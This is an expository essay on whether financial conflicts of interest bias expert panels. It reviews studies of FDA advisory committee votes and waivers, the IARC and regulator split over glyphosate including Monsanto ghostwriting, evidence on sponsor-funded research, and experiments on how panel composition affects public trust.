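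The FDA replied that members had tended to vote against the interests of the companies that paid them. Lurie and colleagues suggested instead that a tie to any drug company may be a sign of a generally favourable attitude to the industry. If they are right, a tie can predict how someone will vote even when the payment didn't change the vote.

The FDA then paid a consultancy to extend the data to early 2008 and to committees on medical devices and biological products. Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues (2009), in *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings*, found no evidence that a tie increased votes in favour of the company concerned.

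Lurie and colleagues also recounted the votes without the members who had conflicts. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at eight and was unchanged at four. A smaller margin does not necessarily mean that the excluded members voted differently from the rest, because removing three members from a unanimous vote of 12 to 0 leaves 9 to 0. More importantly, the recount did not reverse the outcome of any meeting. Most votes were not as close as those on Bextra and Vioxx, which fell outside the study's dates.

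A much larger study, Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It separated members with ties only to the sponsor from those who also had ties to its competitors. The results are odds ratios, which compare the number of yes votes per no vote in two groups. The last column of the table converts them into percentages for a question on which members without ties split evenly.

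| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Expected yes votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 50% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 | 54% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

The result for members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors could easily be chance. The other two results are statistically significant, but the estimate for advisory boards is imprecise. Its reported p-value of 0.005 implies a confidence interval from roughly 1.6 to 15, so the true effect could be modest or very large.

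If companies choose advisers who already like their drugs, banning the payments would not change how these advisers vote, but excluding them from the committee would still remove a predictable bias. People with ties to several companies may have offsetting interests, or may be the experts every company wants. A rule that counted ties would exclude them before it excluded an adviser to one firm, who seems more likely to be biased. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that "not all ties are alike" and that a simple tally would lose "some good along with the bad".

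### Ties that the official definition misses

The results depend on whom researchers count as having a tie. Zuckerman, who headed a think tank on women's health, objected in *FDA Panels* that the FDA counted only ties from the previous 12 months. Zuckerman's example was a meeting on Yaz, Bayer's contraceptive pill. Members with extensive earlier ties to Bayer needed no waiver, and their votes helped keep the pill on the market. A study that counts such people as free of ties will underestimate the difference in voting between members with and without ties.

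The FDA can also authorise people to serve when a tie is not a legal conflict but might make a reasonable person doubt their impartiality. It does not publish these authorisations. Lurie later worked at the FDA and, with colleagues there, examined them for meetings between 2008 and 2014. *Association of Appearance of Conflicts of Interest With Voting Behavior* (Xu, Emenanjo and colleagues, 2017) found 201 authorisations across 385 meetings and no association with how people voted. In testimony for CSPI (2024), Lurie called the result reassuring but admitted the study was "not highly powered", meaning it could have missed a real effect.

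Studies using broader definitions of financial ties have not settled whether ties change votes. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a weak positive link between ties and votes for approval using the FDA's narrow definition, and a significant negative link using a wider one. Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, identified members' ties from their scientific papers and from reports to the government. Members with ties were more likely to vote yes. A statistical model estimated that they were also more skilled, and that removing their ties would have changed their votes only slightly.

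In *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand (2026) reviewed 18 studies published between 2006 and 2022. They judged the evidence linking financial ties to members' votes to be mixed, and some studies found no significant association.

All these studies examine people who had already passed the FDA's screening. The Los Angeles Times reported that 80 per cent of committee members' consulting agreements in Lurie's data were worth $10,000 or less. The weak links between financial ties and votes may mean that modest ties do little harm, or that the FDA had already removed the people most likely to be biased. The studies provide little evidence of how a manufacturer's employee would vote on the employer's own drug, since even the industry representative on these committees cannot vote on products.

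### Influence in the discussion

A member can also sway colleagues before the vote. Zuckerman had attended dozens of meetings and noticed that members with ties to the company often talked more than others, perhaps because they knew more. Some asked the company easy questions or steered discussion towards topics that helped it. Many other members said nothing until they had to explain their votes.

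A biased member who persuades colleagues can look harmless. Suppose two members of a committee of twelve have financial ties, and the other ten would split five to five without them. The two persuade three of the five opponents, and the drug wins by 10 votes to 2. A researcher who subtracts the two members' votes gets 8 to 2 and concludes that they made no difference, although the committee would have been deadlocked without them. If they had persuaded everyone, the comparison of individual votes would have left out the vote because it was unanimous.

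Lurie and colleagues looked for this by checking whether committees with a higher proportion of conflicted members were more favourable to drugs. They found no such link, but with only 76 meetings they could have missed a moderate effect. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) quotes the FDA as describing "contribution to the discussion" as each member's main impact.

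Committees also hear from members of the public, and the evidence linking financial ties to support for a drug is stronger for these speakers than for committee members. In the studies that Gentilini and colleagues reviewed, about a quarter of public speakers disclosed a financial conflict, and their odds of supporting the drug were 3.0 to 6.1 times those of other speakers. A newer study of 161 meetings between 2015 and 2023 found that 43 per cent of public speakers reported a conflict, according to Mass General Brigham's *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory Meetings*.

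A company that pays for patients to travel to a meeting will naturally choose patients whom the drug has helped. The committee therefore hears from too many satisfied patients and too few of the others, even if the payment does not change what they say. Rules for committee members do not fix this. Several of the reviewed studies suggested that conflicts among members declined after the 2007 law, but there was no similar decline among public speakers.

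### Expertise among members with waivers

The FDA justified its waivers by citing the "shared pool" dilemma, and it hired the same consultancy to test whether members with ties were more expert. *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, 2007) covered 124 standing members at 16 meetings. It combined each member's number of publications, years of experience and h-index into a single expertise score. A scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have each received at least 20 citations.

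Members with waivers had an average score of 0.40, compared with 0.31 for the rest. The score measures general standing in science, not knowledge of a particular drug. It also favours older researchers and fields where people publish a lot, and company funding may help a scientist publish more.

The consultants found almost no correlation between members' expertise and the dollar value of their conflicts, which had a median of $14,500. This suggests the FDA could exclude the members with the largest financial interests without losing the most expert of those who needed waivers.

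The consultants also looked for people to replace 17 members with waivers and found 70 candidates who scored at least as well as the average member with a waiver. But based on their published disclosures, many of the candidates seemed likely to need waivers too. The consultants did not ask any of the 70 whether they were willing to serve. They concluded that the chance of creating a panel without conflicts was "speculative", and that trying could be slow and expensive.

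Their figures give a rough idea of the loss. If three members of a committee of ten have waivers, the average score is 0.337. Replacing those three with typical members who do not need waivers would lower it to 0.31, a fall of about 8 per cent.

Averages can hide cases in which a committee lost an essential expert. In September 2005, an FDA committee considered muraglitazar, a diabetes drug that might harm the heart. No cardiologist took part, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict of interest. The committee voted 8 to 1 to support the drug for use on its own. The next month, independent cardiologists published an analysis showing that trial patients who took the drug had about twice the risk of death, heart attack or stroke. The manufacturer later abandoned it. A cardiologist on the committee might not have changed the vote, but would have been the member most likely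 to notice the problem.

### What happened after the 2007 law

The FDA Amendments Act, in force from October 2007, limited the rate at which the FDA could grant waivers and lowered the limit each year until 2012. The FDA could still grant an expert a waiver if their expertise was essential, and could let them join the discussion without voting. In 2008 the agency said it would normally exclude anyone with conflicting interests worth more than $50,000, half the previous limit for investments.

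In practice the law excluded most members with financial conflicts. Cooper and Golec found that the average expertise of committee members then fell sharply, while members became more likely to vote for approval. Supporters of the law had wanted the opposite, because they worried that committees were approving unsafe drugs. One possible explanation is that less expert members are less likely to spot weaknesses in a company's trials. Cooper and Golec found stronger evidence that characteristics such as expertise influenced votes than that financial ties did. An earlier version of their paper, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, also linked votes to members' associations with advocacy groups.

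The fall in expertise is easier to attribute to the law than the rise in yes votes is. Losing members who tended to have stronger scientific records would directly lower the average, although measures based on these records can miss practical knowledge. A fall much larger than the 8 per cent in the rough calculation above would suggest that the new members had weaker records than the existing members without ties.

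Votes could also have changed for other reasons. The same law gave the FDA new powers to require safety studies and restrictions after approval, so members may have been more willing to vote for a drug with uncertain risks. It also required the agency either to send each drug with a new active ingredient to a committee or to explain why it had not. If this made the cases committees saw more straightforward on average, approval votes would have risen even with the same members.

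Voting procedures also changed. FDA's *Advisory Committee Guidance Documents* lists new ones dated August 2008. Members had often voted one after another, so later voters could follow earlier ones, and the FDA now wanted them to vote at the same time. All these changes came within about a year of the new conflict rules, so it is hard to say how much of the rise in yes votes came from losing experts.

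The funding of this research also deserves scrutiny. Cooper and Golec's project began at the Searle Civil Justice Institute, part of George Mason University's Law & Economics Center. Zuckerman, who spoke at a congressional briefing the institute organised, noted that its funding came from the late Daniel Searle, a former head of the drug company G.D. Searle. The institute's board of overseers, which helped choose topics and raise money, included a lawyer from GlaxoSmithKline in 2013 and one from Pfizer in 2015.

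Other researchers in this debate also had interests. The FDA paid for the consultants' reports while it was defending its use of waivers, and Public Citizen had threatened in 2001 to sue the agency for more disclosure. But the votes and transcripts are public, so a sceptic can check the results. The main finding that Cooper and Golec share with Ackerley and colleagues is that members with ties tend to have stronger scientific records, and Kyle and Camara found this too.

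### Vacancies, the 2012 relaxation and the 2026 audit

The FDA had trouble filling seats after the rules became stricter. Pink Sheet's *Conflict Over Conflicts* reported about five years later that the agency had reduced its vacancies but was still missing its targets, especially on drug committees. The head of the FDA's drug centre said the near-ban on members with conflicts had made it hard to find people with experience in highly technical fields.

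Some of the difficulty was probably avoidable. GAO had reported in 2008 that the FDA relied heavily on word of mouth to find members and might have found more candidates by searching more widely.

Congress removed the cap on waivers in 2012, but the FDA did not return to its old practice. Its commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, had asked officials to reduce the number of members with waivers. From 2015 to 2024, the annual share of meeting participants with waivers ranged from zero to almost 4 per cent, according to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026). Removing the cap therefore provides little evidence of what would happen if the excluded experts returned.

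The auditors examined 17 meetings of the committees that review opioid painkillers, held between June 2018 and May 2025. The FDA sent members 496 invitations to these meetings. Conflicts led to 15 recusals, and the agency granted one waiver, to a member with shares worth between $25,000 and $50,000 in two competing companies. It also authorised members to take part seven times despite an appearance of partiality.

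The cancer drugs committee had more conflicts. Over a similar period, the FDA sent 673 invitations, recorded 57 recusals and granted 24 waivers, more than for any other drug committee. Many cancer specialists run trials for companies, so the agency presumably had fewer experts without conflicts to choose from. These numbers exclude experts the FDA never invited because it expected them to have a conflict.

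GAO could not establish from public documents how the FDA decides who has a disqualifying conflict. The agency withdrew its guidance on such decisions in 2019 and still had not issued the replacement that a 2012 law requires. FDA staff also rely on what members declare and do not check other sources. GAO recommended that the agency set a date for the new guidance, publish its current method in the meantime and explain how it assesses guest speakers. The health department agreed to all three recommendations.

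HBW Insight's *Current, Former US FDA Advisory Committee Members' Reform Idea* reported in 2024 that some current and former committee members want the FDA to admit more people with conflicts. The agency has also been consulting its committees less often, which limits the expertise they can contribute whatever the conflict rules. About half of new drugs went before a committee in 2010, compared with 6 per cent in 2021, according to AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*.

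### Whether the committees were right

A rise in votes for approval is bad only if the extra votes went to drugs that should have been rejected. Zuckerman, who opposed financial ties, also complained that many members did not understand statistics. One example was a committee that supported bedaquiline, a tuberculosis drug made by Janssen, even though patients in a trial were five times as likely to die on it as on standard treatment. Later, much larger studies linked bedaquiline to fewer deaths, and in 2018 WHO made it a core treatment for drug-resistant tuberculosis. The committee may have reasoned badly from the trial it had, but its recommendation now looks right.

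Golec and Cooper (2015), in *FDA Advisory Committees*, tried to judge the quality of votes by comparing them with the FDA's final decisions. Members with conflicts were about 40 per cent less likely than others to disagree with the agency when it approved a drug. RAPS's *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees* reports, from the same research, that committees whose conflicts favoured the drug recommended approval 80 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for committees without conflicts. The FDA went on to approve 90 per cent of the drugs in the first group and 71 per cent in the second, so the higher recommendation rate may reflect better drugs rather than bias.

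The FDA's decision is a weak test of whether a vote was right, because the agency takes the vote into account. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, which covers 2010 to 2021, found that when the agency and its advisers disagreed, the agency was more likely to favour approval. Members who tend to vote yes would therefore agree with the agency more often even if they judged the drugs no better. Golec and Cooper also compared votes with investors' predictions, using share prices, and found that members with and without conflicts disagreed with those predictions equally often. But investors try to predict whether a drug will reach the market, which is not quite the same as whether patients should take it.

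Canen and Iaryczower used transcripts of FDA committee meetings from 2007 to 2020 to model how members learn from company and FDA presenters' answers. They estimated that seven of the 15 committees had more than an 80 per cent chance of making the right recommendation, and four had less than a 50 per cent chance. The four did badly mainly because they were too ready to approve drugs or too ready to reject them, not because they had worse information.

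In the model, shortening the discussion generally made recommendations much less accurate. Replacing the members with government scientists or researchers from leading institutions helped some committees and not others. The model uses what people said at the meeting, rather than patients' later outcomes, to infer whether a drug deserved approval. It also assumes that members have no private information about the drug, so it cannot measure the knowledge a committee loses by excluding an insider.

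## Glyphosate: what changes when company studies are left out

The dispute over glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, is mainly about evidence, whereas disputes over FDA drug committees are about who sits on them, because all members see the same evidence. None of the main bodies that assessed whether glyphosate causes cancer gave its makers a vote, but these bodies read different studies and reached different conclusions.

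In March 2015 an IARC working group of 17 scientists classed glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer, and in 2016 EPA staff reached a similar view for the doses people are likely to encounter. Tens of thousands of Americans with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the white blood cells, later sued Monsanto, which developed the glyphosate product Roundup. The lawsuits gave scientists on both sides a chance to earn money from the dispute.

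### Public studies and company files

In a statement on the case, IARC (2017) confirmed that its experts had followed its usual rule of using only publicly available evidence. The rule applies regardless of who paid for a study. But pesticide makers seldom publish the tests they submit for approval, so in practice the rule excludes most of these tests.

Regulators do almost the opposite. They require manufacturers to commission tests under official laboratory rules, and they read the full reports. *Novel strategies and new tools to curtail the health effects of pesticides* argues that regulators give little weight to sound published studies that did not follow those rules.

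The difference is smaller for long-term animal studies than one might expect. Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues (2017), who worked for the European authority and its German counterpart, explained the European assessment in *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity*. They knew of only one published long-term study of pure glyphosate, which found no increase in tumours in rats. IARC therefore based its finding that glyphosate causes cancer in animals on six company studies, two in mice and four in rats, which it knew from summaries in public reports. Without company-funded evidence, it would have had almost no basis for that finding.

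The European assessors had the full reports and five more studies they considered valid. In the two mouse studies among these five, tumours rose significantly with the dose in four comparisons, which involved the kidneys, the blood vessels and, in both studies, the lymphatic system. The assessors attributed these increases to chance or to extreme doses. IARC's experts might well have read some of them as further evidence that glyphosate causes cancer, so the public-data rule may have excluded support for their own conclusion.

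### Benbrook's count

The two sets of evidence differ most on genotoxicity (damage to genetic material). Benbrook (2019), in *How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions*, counted the tests each agency listed in its main tables. The figures below cover pure glyphosate and the products that contain it.

| Type of test | Positive company tests | Positive published tests |
|---|---|---|
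| Mutations in bacteria | 0 of 51 | 1 of 7 |
| Chromosome fragments (micronuclei) in live mammals | 1 of 29 | 9 of 19 |
| Direct DNA damage | 0 of 2 | 56 of 65 |
| All types, including others | 1 of 95 | 84 of 117 |

More than half of the company tests used bacteria, which almost never react to glyphosate, while academic laboratories mostly looked for direct DNA damage. The EPA requires only one bacterial test for an active ingredient. Some repetition was unavoidable because several firms sell glyphosate and each had to meet the EPA's data requirements, but Benbrook doubted that dozens more tests had any scientific value.

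This difference in the choice of tests explains slightly more than half of the gap. For pure glyphosate, 67 per cent of published tests were positive, compared with 2 per cent of company tests. If academic laboratories had run the companies' mix of tests and kept their own rate of positive results for each type, about 30 per cent would have been positive. The rest of the gap comes from different results in the same type of test. These shares are rough estimates, because some of the rates come from only two published tests.

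The European assessors had already given reasons to distrust many of the positive results. In live mammals, the positive results came mostly from injecting glyphosate into the abdomen at nearly lethal doses, at which dying cells can break up their own DNA. People take in glyphosate through food or skin, and tests in which animals swallowed it were almost all negative.

Benbrook counted a test as positive if at least one dose produced a statistically significant effect and the EPA or IARC agreed. With four doses and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm at each, a harmless substance would produce at least one false alarm about 19 per cent of the time. Academics may also be slower to publish negative results. However, Benbrook found that company researchers sometimes saw a reaction but reported a negative result because they considered the dose too toxic or the route irrelevant. Their judgement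 may have been right, but it benefited the company they worked for.

Benbrook had served since 2016 as an expert witness for people suing over glyphosate. The paper declares this and states that the lawyers had no role in it. The journal sought ten reviews instead of its usual two to four, and one reviewer recommended rejection. The counts come from public tables, so a sceptic can repeat them.

### Hazard, products and statistics

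Critics of IARC often attribute its disagreement with regulators over glyphosate to its focus on hazard. Kabat (2019), in *Who's Afraid of Roundup?*, complained that IARC considers evidence of possible cancer however irrelevant it is to people's actual exposure. The focus on hazard explains part of the difference with the EPA, whose conclusion covers only doses relevant to human health. It doesn't explain the difference with the European Chemicals Agency, which also assessed only the hazard and declined in 2017 to classify glyphosate as a carcinogen.

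Another difference is that IARC assessed glyphosate and its products together, while the European authority assessed the pure chemical and left the products to national governments. Farmers never spray pure glyphosate. The products also contain surfactants, which help it enter plants and can themselves damage human cells. In one experiment that Benbrook cites, a Roundup product damaged the DNA of human blood cells at a fiftieth of the concentration needed with pure glyphosate. Benbrook thought IARC would probably have chosen a lower cancer classification if it had accepted the regulators' limits on what to assess.

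A workshop report, *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent*, instead attributes the split mainly to how the agencies judged the animal studies, and gives little weight to hazard or products.

One of the mouse studies shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of statistical test. The table gives the number of male mice with kidney tumours at each daily dose, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight.

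| Dose | 0 | 157 | 814 | 4,841 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice with tumours | 1 of 49 | 0 of 49 | 1 of 50 | 3 of 50 |

If only the highest-dose group is compared with the undosed group, a difference this large or larger would arise by chance about 32 per cent of the time. A trend test, which checks whether tumours increase with dose across all four groups, gives a probability of about 3 per cent, so only the trend is significant by the usual 5 per cent standard. IARC relied on the trend. The European assessors gave it less weight because the direct comparison did not confirm it, and because the highest dose was almost five times the recommended maximum for such studies and made the mice ill in other ways.

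According to the workshop report, the EPA, which reasoned similarly, broke its own guidelines. The guidelines treat a significant result in either test as enough to rule out chance, and requiring both makes it easier to miss a real carcinogen. The European assessors could reply that a large set of studies will produce some significant trends by chance. Twelve studies with two sexes and ten types of tumour would involve 240 tests, of which up to 12 could reach the 5 per cent standard by chance. In 2022 a US appeals court set aside the EPA's cancer assessment (Benbrook, Mesnage and Sawyer, 2023, *Genotoxicity Assays Published since 2016 Shed New Light on the Oncogenic Potential*). The judges found, among other things, that the agency had not followed its guidelines.

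Leaving out company studies therefore explains only part of the disagreement. It also does not make IARC consistently stricter than the EU. Tarazona and colleagues found that IARC and the EU had given equivalent classifications to 29 of the 53 pesticides both had assessed, and that the EU was often stricter on the rest.

### The cohort study IARC did not count

IARC's rule also excluded evidence that no company had paid for. Aaron Blair, who chaired the glyphosate working group, was a senior researcher on the Agricultural Health Study, a US government study that follows more than 50,000 people who apply pesticides. By 2015 Blair and colleagues had drafted papers with new results on glyphosate but had not published them. The statistician David Spiegelhalter read the drafts for Reuters and found no sign of a link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma. According to the Reuters report,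 republished by Food Quality & Safety, Blair acknowledged in the litigation that the data would have changed IARC's analysis.

Blair told DTN's *Scientist* (2017) that this was not a case of holding back information. IARC replied that its staff had not known of the results and that its working group considered no unpublished data from any study. The working group had reviewed the cohort's earlier published results, which were also negative, as The Epidemiology Monitor pointed out. Gillam (2017), writing for a campaign group, accused Reuters of misrepresenting the affair, and the campaign group later added that Monsanto had given the reporter the documents and talking points. Monsanto's involvement is a reason to check the Reuters story against the documents, but it doesn't change the cohort data.

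The researchers published the full results in late 2017. The heaviest users of glyphosate developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma at 0.87 times the rate of people who had never used it (confidence interval 0.64 to 1.20). These results might have led IARC to call the human evidence "inadequate" instead of "limited". If its finding on animals had stayed the same, IARC would normally have classified glyphosate as "possibly carcinogenic", although it can choose "probably carcinogenic" if it has strong evidence of how a substance could cause cancer in people.

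IARC has good reason not to make exceptions for unpublished data that a member happens to know about, because other members can't check the figures and members could mention only the results they liked. But the chair knew that a large study was nearly ready, so IARC could have postponed the meeting or pressed for publication first.

IARC's other embarrassment involved Christopher Portier, a retired US government scientist who received a part-time salary from the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group. IARC disclosed this and made Portier an invited specialist, who could speak but not vote. Within weeks of the meeting, he was consulting for lawyers who represented people suing Monsanto, and he then led more than 90 scientists in publicly defending IARC's finding. IARC had dealt with the tie it knew about, but a declaration form cannot cover work that a person has not yet accepted.

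Manufacturers have used conflict rules against their critics too. In 2016 the pesticide makers' trade association accused the epidemiologist Peter Infante of bias against industry, and the EPA dropped him from its outside panel on glyphosate. Infante, Melnick and two colleagues later defended IARC in *IARC Monographs Program and public health under siege by corporate interests*, and argued that only scientists without conflicts of interest should settle such disputes. One of the colleagues, James Huff, declared that he had consulted for plaintiffs in the glyphosate litigation.

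### A safety review that Monsanto helped to write

Ghostwriting lets a company influence an assessment without sitting on the panel or openly submitting a study. In 2000 a toxicology journal published a review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, which concluded that Roundup posed no risk to human health. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) describes an internal Monsanto email that emerged in 2017. In it, an employee proposed saving money on a new paper by having the company write it, while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee recalled that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review the same way.

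Researchers and officials kept citing the review. Alexander Kaurov and the historian Naomi Oreskes found that it was among the most cited 0.1 per cent of papers on glyphosate. They reported in Undark (2025) that a Monsanto employee had hoped it would become "the" reference on the subject. They asked the journal to withdraw it, and the journal's co-editor did so in late 2025, citing the hidden authorship and possible undisclosed payments. The co-editor also objected that the review's conclusion about cancer rested only on Monsanto's unpublished studies, though at least five other long-term studies existed.

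Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, replied that the review's acknowledgements had thanked Monsanto's scientists. Williams's college had looked for evidence of ghostwriting in 2017 and found none. In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) called on the journal to reverse the retraction. The 66 signatories argued that nobody had found a scientific error, that rival companies owned the missing studies, and that later reviews with access to them reached the same conclusion.

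The review's conclusions may be correct, and the editor took no position on whether glyphosate causes cancer. But people read a review partly to learn how someone without a stake judges the evidence, and they can't learn that from a review the manufacturer wrote, even if every sentence in it is true.

*Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that Taylor & Francis is examining a 2013 review of genotoxicity and a 2015 review of animal studies. Both papers' authors stand by their work. The 2015 review named a Monsanto employee as an author, and its lead author, the toxicologist Helmut Greim, is one of the 66 people who signed the call to reverse the earlier retraction. John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies research practices, told AFP that ghostwritten papers are very hard to find without litigation (TerraDaily),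 so nobody knows how common they are.

The European Food Safety Authority said in 2017 that ghostwriting in such reviews would not have changed its assessment. This is plausible, because it had the original studies. But company text can enter an official report more directly, even when company employees are kept out of the judgement, as they were in Europe. In 2019 two researchers working for members of the European Parliament compared the German regulator's draft assessment with the manufacturers' application. They found that the regulator had copied about half of the text in its chapters on published health studies. The regulator replied that reusing an applicant's text was normal and that it had checked the content.

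### The funding effect

The best general evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues published a review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. They combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the product worked (confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 independent studies were favourable, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would be. The ratio for favourable overall conclusions was 1.34. Sponsored studies also more often had conclusions that did not match their own results. For results on harm, which matter most to a risk assessment, the ratio was 1.37, but the interval of 0.64 to 2.93 is too wide to show whether sponsorship had any effect.

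Lundh and colleagues then checked whether sponsored studies were of lower quality. The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on randomisation, loss of patients and selective reporting of outcomes, and better on blinding (keeping patients or doctors from knowing who received which treatment). Differences in quality, as usually measured, therefore could not explain the difference in results.

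Companies can get favourable results from well-run studies by choosing a weak rival treatment, or a dose or outcome measure that favours their product, or by not publishing disappointing trials. Some favourable results may also have an innocent explanation, since companies have good reason to pay for large trials only of products they expect to work.

Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes reported a starker pattern in 2005 for bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. Of 104 government-funded animal studies, 94 had found effects at low doses, compared with none of 11 company-funded studies. Some of the company studies had used a strain of rat that responds poorly to oestrogen, the hormone that bisphenol A imitates. A study using that strain can miss the effects even if it follows every official rule.

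### Discarding, discounting or releasing company studies

Discarding sponsored studies is simple and removes the temptation to manipulate them. But for a chemical like glyphosate, it would also remove nearly all the long-term animal evidence, including the results that persuaded IARC. Companies would have less reason to run good studies, and governments would have to pay for replacements.

A panel could keep the company studies but give less weight to those that find no harm. Suppose an independent test detects a harmful chemical 80 per cent of the time and wrongly flags a harmless one 10 per cent of the time, while a company test detects a harmful chemical 50 per cent of the time and wrongly flags a harmless one 5 per cent of the time. A panel that begins with even odds of harm should lower its estimate to 18 per cent after a negative independent test, but only to 34 per cent after a negative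 company test. After a positive company test, the estimate should rise to 91 per cent, slightly higher than after a positive independent test. Discounting all company results equally would therefore be a mistake, because positive company results are at least as informative as positive independent ones.

In practice, the panel doesn't know these percentages. Cochrane's ratios are averages for medical research and are a poor guide to a particular pesticide. Repeating tests that share the same weakness adds almost no information, so the panel should not count 50 negative bacterial tests as 50 separate reassurances. Panels would do better to judge each study's choice of dose, animal and test than to apply a standard penalty based on who funded it.

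Both approaches leave the panel with whatever the company chose to submit. Requiring companies to register and release all their studies addresses this more directly, and the EU now makes companies notify it of studies before starting them. Older studies can also be released. In 2019 the EU's General Court ruled that the European Food Safety Authority could not keep unpublished glyphosate cancer studies secret to protect the manufacturers' commercial interests. A law can still protect companies' investment in published studies by forbidding rivals to use them to get their own products approved.

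Releasing company data allows people with the opposite interest to look for mistakes. Greim's review, now under investigation, had published tumour counts from 14 company studies. IARC's experts found the information too limited to evaluate in 2015, but Portier later analysed data from 13 studies and in 2020 reported 37 significant increases in tumours. Regulators have not accepted this reading, but both sides can now argue from the same studies, and readers can see that they disagree over trend tests, high doses and chance.

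Releasing the company studies can't fill every gap. Benbrook noted that all the companies' long-term animal studies used pure glyphosate, so finding out whether the products themselves cause cancer would require new studies. Funding them publicly would avoid another argument about the sponsor.

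## Whether exclusion makes a panel's findings more trusted and accepted

Even an accurate assessment does little good if people ignore it. Advocates of exclusion expect the public to trust a panel more when it has no interested members, and they hope governments and companies will then act on its findings. Trust and action both probably depend on whether people think the rules for choosing members are fair. Researchers have studied public trust most closely, but they have usually measured trust in a single study rather than in a panel.

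### Studies with a company among the partners

Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, recruited 526 American adults through an online marketplace for small tasks and asked them about a planned study of whether small amounts of trans fats in food are harmful. The possible partners were the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group. Each participant read about one of the 15 possible combinations of partners and rated its fairness from 1 to 7, for example by judging whether the partners would hide findings that did not suit them.

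Including Kellogg's in a research partnership lowered the partnership's fairness rating by 0.92 points. Including the Union of Concerned Scientists raised it by 0.41, while Purdue and the CDC made no clear difference. In a second experiment, 627 people read about research into possible health benefits of genetically modified grains, and including Kellogg's lowered the rating by 0.73 points. People who considered a partnership less fair were also less willing to use its results, for example when deciding what to eat.

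In the trans fat experiment, adding other partners only partly offset the damage from including Kellogg's. The company scored 3.64 alone and 4.56 with all three other partners, but those three scored 5.29 without it. These averages are rough, because each group had only about 30 people. Another 222 people gave their views in their own words. Of those who read about a partnership that included Kellogg's, 69 per cent described the company as a problem, and 30 per cent thought the other partners might keep it in check.

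A follow-up, *Conflict of Interest Mitigation Procedures May Have Little Influence*, tested three safeguards on 1,263 people. A contract that gave the university scientists sole control of the study raised the fairness rating by 0.42 points, and an independent advisory board raised it by 0.28. A promise to publish all the data raised it by 0.17, which could be due to chance. Adding Kellogg's to a partnership between Purdue and the campaign group lowered the rating by 0.96 points, so no single safeguard made up for the company's presence.

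A further experiment with 1,076 people was slightly more encouraging. Without safeguards, Purdue scored 4.45 with Kellogg's as its partner and 5.81 with the campaign group. A promise of open data raised the score with Kellogg's to 5.17, closing about half the gap. The score was 5.01 when the partners promised all three safeguards, so adding more safeguards did not seem to help further.

In a Pew Research Center survey, 58 per cent of Americans said they trusted research less if industry had funded it, 57 per cent said they trusted it more if the data were public, and 52 per cent said they trusted it more after an independent review.

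A company's control over a study may affect trust more than the money it pays. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, asked economists and members of the US public how far they believed a paper's findings before and after learning of a conflict of interest. Conflicts reduced trust by 28 per cent on average. A $1 million consulting fee reduced it only slightly more than a $10,000 fee, by 44 per cent compared with 37 per cent. Trust fell by 52 per cent when a company supplied the data and kept the right to review the results, but rose by 12 per cent when the company waived that right.

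This gives some support for accepting a company's evidence while denying it control over the conclusion. But a safeguard can reassure people without making the research more reliable, and misplaced trust in a biased panel would be worse than suspicion. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in experiments where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying.

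### Boards with more or fewer industry scientists

A panel differs from a single study because its members read many studies and can correct one another. Drummond, Gray and colleagues (2020), in *Public perceptions of federal science advisory boards depend on their composition*, tested trust in panels directly. They described the EPA's Science Advisory Board to a nationally representative sample of 900 US adults, telling each participant at random that industry scientists held 80, 50 or 20 per cent of the seats and academics the rest.

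Participants trusted a board with an academic majority more than one with an industry majority, by 0.44 points on a 7-point scale for making unbiased recommendations and by 0.32 points for using the best available science. An evenly split board produced more than half of the gain in perceived impartiality. These figures adjust for participants' values and backgrounds, and the differences were generally smaller without that adjustment.

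The gain depended heavily on people's politics. The academic board's advantage in perceived impartiality grew by 0.22 points for each step towards the liberal end of a seven-point political scale. The model predicts an advantage of about 0.9 points among people two steps more liberal than average, and none among people two steps more conservative. Replacing industry scientists with academics may reassure only part of the public.

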